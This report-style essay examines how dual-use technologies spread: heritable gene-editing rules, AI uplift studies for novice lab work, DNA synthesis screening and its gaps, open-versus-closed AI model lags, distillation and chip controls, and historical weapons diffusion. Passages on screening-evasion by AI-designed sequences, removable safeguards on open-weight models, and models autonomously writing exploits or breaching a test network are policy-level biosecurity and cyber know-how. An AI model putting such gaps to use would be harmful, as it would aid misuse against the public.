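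The university responded by dismissing He within two months, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. From March 2021, Chinese criminal law made implanting an edited embryo an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, including Charpentier and Zhang, called for a moratorium on heritable editing, and the World Health Organization published recommendations in 2021. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found no country that explicitly permitted pregnancies with edited embryos and 75 that prohibited them, many under rules older than CRISPR.

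The rules and norms had some effect. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to edit embryos, and the health ministry in Moscow said this would be premature. No one else announced a birth in the years that followed. But such rules are more likely to work on heritable editing than on a secret weapons programme, because a birth is hard to hide for long, the scientist usually wants credit, and few governments see an advantage in editing embryos. The norm may not last. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to use.

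### How much laboratory skill still matters

CRISPR itself is now beyond control, though the same is not true of all biology. The methods are in journals and the materials arrive by post. An export control would have had to start before early 2013, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of CRISPR. ORF Middle East, a research institute, lists wider access to specialised knowledge and do-it-yourself laboratories among the things that make misuse harder to prevent.

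A published method can be hard to carry out without practical experience. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet specialists needed years to get an anthrax weapon into production at a second plant, although they had the first plant's written procedures. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed a superpower's programme, and it would probably hold back amateurs much more. AI models might lower this barrier, because they can answer questions and examine photographs of a failed experiment, as a supervisor would.

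In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through nearly every procedure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

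The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. Experts had forecast that 12% of the internet group would finish, and about half that many did. With so few successes, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

In November 2026 a second team reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, though the 29 may have been the more able participants. Wrong advice therefore explains part of the low success rate, and poor laboratory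 technique explains less of it than the original figures suggested. The team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but it checked only the newer models' advice and did not test whether novices could use it in a laboratory.

AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had only 57 participants. Chan and colleagues also describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that planned gene-editing experiments which junior researchers then carried out successfully. This is the most direct evidence on gene editing, but junior researchers already have laboratory experience.

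Working scientists mostly doubt that AI can replace hands-on laboratory skill. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), many said that it could not match what they judge by sight, touch or smell. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a Google and MIT report that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. But these scientists were thinking of difficult research. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard.

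The evidence suggests that the need for tacit knowledge still slows novices down but is a weaker barrier than it looked in early 2026. It protects least against people with some training, whom the 2025 trial excluded.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who designs a DNA sequence on a computer still has to turn it into a physical molecule, and most laboratories order the molecule from a company. The company can check who is ordering and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This screening is meant to stop people from building a dangerous organism out of purchased parts, and it doesn't restrict ordinary gene editing. The risk became a practical concern in 2002, when American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

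Screening of nucleic acid synthesis in the United States began as a voluntary practice in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

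NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules under which federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government used to accept suppliers' own assurances but will now test the screening software itself. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that approved software has cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

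Private companies and individuals who take no federal money are exempt, and they are the customers a malicious buyer could most easily imitate. Suppliers that screen every customer must also compete with suppliers that avoid the cost of screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bipartisan bills to require screening are before both houses of Congress.

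Other gaps would remain even if Congress acted. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that synthesisers already in laboratories are not covered and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it (quoted in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*, Wang 2026). Much screening software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI tools can design sequences that work the same way but look different.

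The American rules also apply only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own. Hopkins expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. That could work well while much of the demand is American, as it is for Addgene's plasmids. But it gives foreign suppliers that sell only in their home markets no reason to screen.

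## Advanced AI models

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier moves so quickly that a list of countries with "advanced AI" would be out of date within months. It is easier to track how a fixed level of ability spreads, such as that of the best public model of June 2026. Developers in a second country match it, someone publishes an equally good model that anyone can download, and the cost of using it falls, each at a different speed.

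| Measure | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|
| First-follower lag for reasoning models | 4 months |
| Chinese developers' lag behind the American frontier in 2026 | about 2 to 8 months |
| Wait for a downloadable model of equal ability | about 2 to 10 months |
| Fall in the cost of using a given capability | about 13-fold a year |
| Countries with developers near the frontier | 2 |
| Countries able to use such models | nearly all |

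Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, give the clearest measure of the lag between the first country to develop an advanced AI technology and the second. The American company OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months later. It is too early to count how many states have advanced models ten years after the first, since even GPT-4 dates only from March 2023.

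### The lag in months

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the same index to the open model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it still led the open models, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so release-day figures understate how far open models trail between releases.

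In June 2026 the company Doubleword fitted a line to the shrinking gap on a related index and, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), extended it to reach zero on that date. Raschka found a lag of 93 days for the same date. The release-day lags show no steady decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

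The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so China's lag behind the leading models is roughly equal to the delay before anyone can download a comparable model. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. The two delays could easily diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading models, so everyone else would wait about six months for a download instead of three, while China's lag would stay the same.

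Other testers mostly find longer lags. CAISI, a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, compares Chinese models with American ones. It has examined DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones.

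| Estimate | Comparison | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | open and closed | general | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed | general | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | open and closed | long tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
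| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | general | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | general | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | open and closed | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | open and closed | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

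p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the models' abilities from all the results together, then compares each Chinese model with the American frontier over time. On its scale, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

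DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI found it eight months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a public set of PhD-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, they scored 44% and 60%. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also practise for a well-known test without making the model much better at other tasks. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of about four months between public and private results, which roughly indicates how much of the catching-up comes from these two effects, though private tests may also measure different skills.

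The lag estimates are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which a closed model had first passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for that score runs from 148 to 159. Taken alone, that range would allow for a lag of anywhere from zero to eight months, though some of the error probably affects all models alike, which would narrow it. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Its average estimate of four months may therefore slightly understate the lag.

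Gaps in test scores are an even poorer measure of how many months or years one country lags behind another. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%, the lowest on record. On an easy test, the follower may score so close to the maximum that the leader cannot be more than three percentage points ahead.

### Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how much depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Even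 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, however, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to write code exploiting 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

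K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, something GLM-5.2 had failed to do a month earlier. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. Still, once it had initial access, K3 could break into small, badly protected systems without human help.

### What a capability costs to use

Once an AI model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 each year. That is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the cost of lithium batteries.

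*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given AI task falls by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost drops to about one-thirteenth of its starting level in a year. After two years, a task that cost $1,000 would cost about $6.

The price in the report's most striking example fell much faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall according to Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 45-fold. It fell faster because costs fall fastest for abilities that have only just reached the frontier. A Chinese summary of the report, 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), puts the rate for these abilities at 75-fold a year, or about 650-fold over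 18 months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold a year on another. At those rates, costs would fall about 600-fold and 10-fold over two years. Developers may also train cheap models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the cost of real work has probably fallen less than the cost of passing tests.

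Both models in the GPQA example come from OpenAI, so a capability can become cheap without anyone releasing model weights. Competition from open models also lowers prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out five months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and was about as good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both could reliably solve, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

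Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as training. A country that waits two years can use today's best abilities for very little money, but it would still have to pay the full price to compete with the best models of that time.

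Developers need much less computation to approach the performance of an existing model than to reach it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and K2.5 scored almost as high less than six months later. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but followers often save a lot of computation because they know which methods worked.

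### How models and know-how spread

Published research is the oldest channel. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, traced citations in patents granted up to 2023 and found that Chinese inventors relied more on recent American work than American inventors did on recent Chinese work. They saw little sign that the two countries' AI research was separating, despite political tension. Patents are a weaker guide to frontier models, since companies can keep their most valuable methods secret, and the data end before most current export restrictions could have had much effect.

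When a developer releases a model's weights, recipients get the finished model and, as with the plasmids that Addgene mails out, needn't repeat the difficult work of making it. The developer can't take the model back, monitor its use or ban users, and AISI notes that users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

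Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware, though not much by government standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. A state could run its own copy on perhaps a million dollars' worth of equipment, though it would need far more to serve a large army or bureaucracy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

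Most users buy access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Like the customers of spyware firms, they are renting, and the developer can monitor them or cut them off. But they can also collect the model's answers and use them to train another model, a process called distillation.

Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips and some engineers to run it, whereas A.Q. Khan's customers needed years to make centrifuges from stolen plans. The company that built the model might never notice the theft, or might choose not to disclose it. Thieves can also take the knowledge used to build and run models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

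People can legally carry tacit knowledge across borders. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States before founding Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. But China no longer depends on returning graduates, if it ever did. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, founded Z.ai, another Chinese AI company.

### The dispute over distillation

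Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

American AI companies have accused Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Few people doubt that Chinese developers distil, but there is disagreement over whether this is the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed or only one of several.

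Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits, which is some evidence that distillation mattered a great deal. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained by distillation can learn only from the answers it gets from another model, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But a developer that had concentrated on popular benchmarks would produce much the same pattern even without distillation.

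Interconnects attributes K3 to Moonshot's competent work on data, algorithms and scale. K3 also beat the models it was supposedly distilled from at front-end coding, which suggests that Moonshot did more than copy them. Distillation can't explain the computing and engineering behind a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, although it may have saved Moonshot a lot of expensive trial and error.

American companies and their Chinese rivals both have an interest in how much of China's progress is attributed to distillation. If distillation is the main cause, American companies can restore their lead by policing their customers, and Chinese progress looks less impressive. The evidence better fits the view that distillation probably saved Chinese developers some months, but that they would be close behind without it. The current crackdown on distillation might have shown how much it matters, but chip controls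 are restricting the same companies at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Chips, money and staff

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese manufacturers have not made up the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them outside China.

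China's lag has hardly changed on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI found an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had since narrowed. If the controls had kept China from making good models, the lag should have grown. They may still have stopped China from closing the gap altogether, and their effect may grow as training gets more expensive. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that chip controls and the distillation crackdown could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

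Export controls on chips probably limit how much AI a country can use more than they limit how good its models are. A company with few chips can devote them to training one good model for several months, but it needs chips every day to run that model. A state with a tenth of its rival's computing power could have a model almost as good and still run only a tenth as many copies, which matters if AI agents do much of the work in research or hacking. None of the estimates of the lag between countries' models include this difference in the number of copies.

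Money is at least as unevenly distributed. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Anthropic now spends about that much on computing every day. Investors have partly filled the gap. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July.

A shortage of skilled staff does not seem to be holding China back. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the frontier of Chinese AI. The shortage is more serious for smaller countries, because people who know how to train very large models can earn enormous salaries in California or Beijing.

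### Unreleased models and faster research

All these lags start from the date when an American company released a model to the public. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model running internally three months before release, a Chinese model that matched it three months after release would be six months behind. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but those that publish weights within days of a launch have less time to do so. Outsiders can hardly measure the performance of unreleased models, and Epoch AI lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score.

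Secrecy therefore makes AI seem to spread faster than it does. It had the opposite effect for nuclear weapons and drones, because the counts missed later adopters that hid what they had.

The private lead may now be growing. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company.

A lag measured in months can understate how much the leader's advantage has grown. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader's pace doubles. After a year, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed eight months earlier. The lag has doubled, but the gap in ability has quadrupled, from four months of progress at the old pace to sixteen.

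That evidence comes from a single company, and followers can also speed up by using open-weight models in their own research or buying access to the leader's models. So far, open models have improved faster than closed ones by at least one measure. Mozilla calculates that the length of task they can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. But that calculation draws on public models, which would reflect a speed-up inside a company only after a delay.

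### Counting developers and countries

By May 2026, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-5, at least four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek) had roughly reached its level, judging by Epoch AI's scores and CAISI's test of DeepSeek. Stricter definitions give fewer. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China, any of which could produce the next surprise.

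All eight developers belong to two countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it and Epoch AI lists it as American. Several other countries, including France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have trained substantial models. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data. None of these countries has a developer that has stayed close to the frontier. France came closest in 2023. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists two models from the Paris company Mistral among that year's key open-weight releases, but the later part of its timeline is almost entirely Chinese.

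Nearly every country uses advanced AI models without developing its own, and most rent access from a supplier. A state that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines counts as a holder under the rule used for drones, because no supplier can switch the model off. Any government with a few capable engineers and about a million dollars could run a model with abilities that were at the frontier less than a year earlier. No one knows how many have done so, because downloads involve no export licences or deliveries that could be counted.

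## Whether technologies now spread faster

Most governments now get new dual-use technologies sooner than they did in the twentieth century, mainly because more suppliers are willing to provide them. There is much less evidence that states have become faster at making these technologies themselves. The table lists the eight cases by starting date.

| Technology | First demonstration | First-follower lag | Ten-year count | Twenty-five-year count | How most holders or users get it |
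|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | 5 months | about 6 | 7 to 11 | build |
| Ballistic missiles | 1942 | 4 years | 2 | about 12 | buy or inherit |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 4 years | 3 | 5 or 6 | build |
| Imaging satellites | 1960 | under 2 years | 2 | 3 | build (other states buy images) |
| Armed MALE drones | 2001 | about 3 years | 3 | about 50 | buy |
| Commercial spyware | 2011, when records begin | unknown | 65 to 80 | too early | rent |
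| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 3 months | 80 to 100 | too early | order by post, then copy |
| Advanced AI (reasoning models) | 2024 | 4 months | too early | too early | rent or download |

The first-follower lag shows no trend. It was five months for poison gas in 1915 and four months for reasoning models in 2024.

The ten-year counts seem to show a sudden acceleration, but they measure different things. None of the first five technologies had reached more than about six states after ten years, while spyware and CRISPR had each reached at least 65. The older figures mostly count states that had built a weapon or a satellite, whereas the spyware figure counts customers and the CRISPR figure counts countries where at least one laboratory used the tool.

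### Makers and buyers

Nuclear weapons and armed drones had each reached three states after ten years, so in 2011 they would have seemed to spread at the same speed. Then China began to export armed drones, and Türkiye followed, while nobody sold nuclear weapons. After 25 years, about 50 states had armed drones and six had nuclear weapons.

The number of states that make a new technology themselves has hardly changed. After 25 years, six states had designed their own armed drones and six had built nuclear weapons, while three had built intercontinental missiles and three had imaging satellites. Chemical weapons, the oldest of these technologies, had the most makers. Gene editing is an exception, since laboratories in 38 countries had shared new CRISPR tools within ten years.

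The raw counts are also not adjusted for the number of independent states, which has risen from roughly 65 in 1940 to about 195 now. After 25 years, between a tenth and a sixth of all states had chemical weapons and about a quarter had armed drones, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts. After ten years, chemical weapons had spread much further than drones, reaching about 9% of states compared with less than 2%.

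### Two centuries of weapons

Eight cases are too few to establish a trend. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) traces 29 weapons technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, across nearly all states from 1816 to 2023. It draws on about 500 sources, including declassified intelligence reports and arms manufacturers' sales records. The data cover whether a state's armed forces or police used a technology in a given year, but not how much of it they had.

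The dataset covers only conventional arms, so it leaves out nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 version also omits naval weapons, because landlocked states don't need them, and ballistic missiles, because Hariri and Wingender began the project to study repression and governments rarely use these missiles against their own people. The version published in April 2026, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, covers 31 technologies and includes ballistic missiles. COW stands for Correlates of War, a long-running project that collects data on conflict.

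Most weapons spread along an S-shaped curve. A few states try the weapon, many others adopt it quickly once it has proved effective, and some adopt it late or never. Hariri and Wingender plot five such curves. Only the breech-loading rifle, the oldest of the five weapons, reached practically every state within 50 years.

Breech-loading rifles spread faster in the 1860s than large armed drones have in the 2020s. Soldiers load these rifles from the rear, which lets them fire three to five times as fast as with a muzzle-loader and reload while lying down. Prussia adopted them first, and only a few of its allies followed until Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 all but a few states had them. Azerbaijan used large armed drones to defeat Armenia in 2020, and over the next five years about 30 more states acquired them, or 15% of the world's states.

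Cost probably explains much of this. Hariri and Wingender suggest that tanks, artillery and jet fighters never reached some small countries because these weapons cost so much more than rifles. Small arms have also stayed cheap. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, an assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century.

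Hariri and Wingender do not test whether weapons in general now spread faster than they used to. Their analysis compares states within each technology, which removes the effect of anything all states had in common, including the period. A state that was at war within ten years of a weapon's introduction adopted it about 2.8 years sooner than an otherwise similar state, and one whose neighbour had adopted it in that time did so about 3.9 years sooner. Above-average wealth and above-average material strength (population, industry and armed forces) were each associated with adoption about four and a half years sooner. When the analysis allowed for lasting differences between states, war and neighbours still mattered, but wealth and strength no longer had a clear effect.

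Long before computers, armed forces often adopted technologies faster than civilians did. The British navy ordered copper sheathing for its first large warships in 1779 and had fitted it to the whole fleet by 1786. That year only 3% of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it, and by 1816 the share was 18%. A navy can order a change for its whole fleet at once, while merchant owners decide ship by ship.

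Weapons also spread to poorer countries faster than civilian technologies did. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, also by Hariri and Wingender, reports that this has been true outside the West since at least 1850. A government can buy modern weapons without having the science or industry to make them. Much of the drone trade therefore follows an old pattern, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons is more unusual.

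### Civilian technologies

There is better evidence that civilian technologies now spread faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the Foresight Institute, the delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

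Studies of more technologies give similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 and puts the average at 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 and puts it at 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
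| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology appears, or by two-thirds over a century. It falls faster in developing countries than in rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* also finds that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

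The trend is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. The choice of starting date matters just as much for armed drones. The end of the data also limits the lags recorded for the newest technologies. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country can have a recorded lag of more than 14 years, and countries that get it later will raise the average.

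Fink and colleagues find an even sharper acceleration after 1990, with lags falling by 5.7% a year. They base that estimate on three generations of mobile network. By the time 4G arrived, most countries already had phone companies, masts and customers from the first two generations, so its two-year lag is a poor guide to how fast something entirely new would spread.

A country may adopt a technology but use very little of it. On average, developing economies use these technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, though 4G is a clear exception. Counts of the states that have drones or AI don't show this difference, since a state with three drones counts as much as one with three hundred.

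### Rivalry between states

The speed at which technologies spread has also risen and fallen over time. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) examines whether the balance of power explains these changes, using data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

Their measure of concentration uses each state's share, π, of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. With n states, it is

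concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The measure of how concentrated power is among states is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if a single state holds all the power. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with the use of new technologies growing by 5.6% a year instead of 4.3%, or about 31% faster.

Milner and Solstad explain this mainly by governments' fear of foreign rivals. New technologies threaten established firms, which lobby governments to block them. When power is spread more evenly between states, a government is more likely to face a serious challenge from abroad, so it has more reason to overrule those firms. Sweden's leaders, for instance, backed the country's first railways partly because they worried about growing competition between states.

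The size of the effect is uncertain. Milner and Solstad have tens of thousands of observations, but every country in a given year shares the same balance of power. That balance changes slowly and tends to become most concentrated after major wars, so the data effectively cover only a few distinct periods. They find that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, which is some evidence that the balance of power was the cause, though a third factor could have driven both.

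Milner and Solstad's secondary explanation, which concerns supply, is more relevant to dual-use technologies. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad think this matters most for cutting-edge technology and for equipment such as missile guidance, where their main theory may apply less well. The supply explanation fits armed drones, since American restraint in selling them stopped having much effect once China was willing to sell.

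### Cost, organisation and willing suppliers

Technologies from the same year can spread at very different speeds, so something other than their date must explain the differences. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, attributes them to cost and to how much an organisation must change its recruiting, training or operations.

The theory explains most of the eight cases well. Spyware costs a government millions rather than billions, and its police and intelligence services already know how to tap phones. Editing genes with CRISPR is cheap and can be done in an ordinary biology laboratory, unlike producing a gene therapy. Intercontinental missiles are expensive and require a large engineering organisation. The theory also fits the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects after 1970, which Hymans blamed on poor management.

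Horowitz's barriers of cost and training do less to explain when armed drones spread. Neither the cost of a Predator nor the training it required changed enough between 2001 and 2011 to explain why drones spread so much faster afterwards. The main change was in who sold them. An exporter lowers both barriers, because it has already paid for development and can supply training and support with the aircraft.

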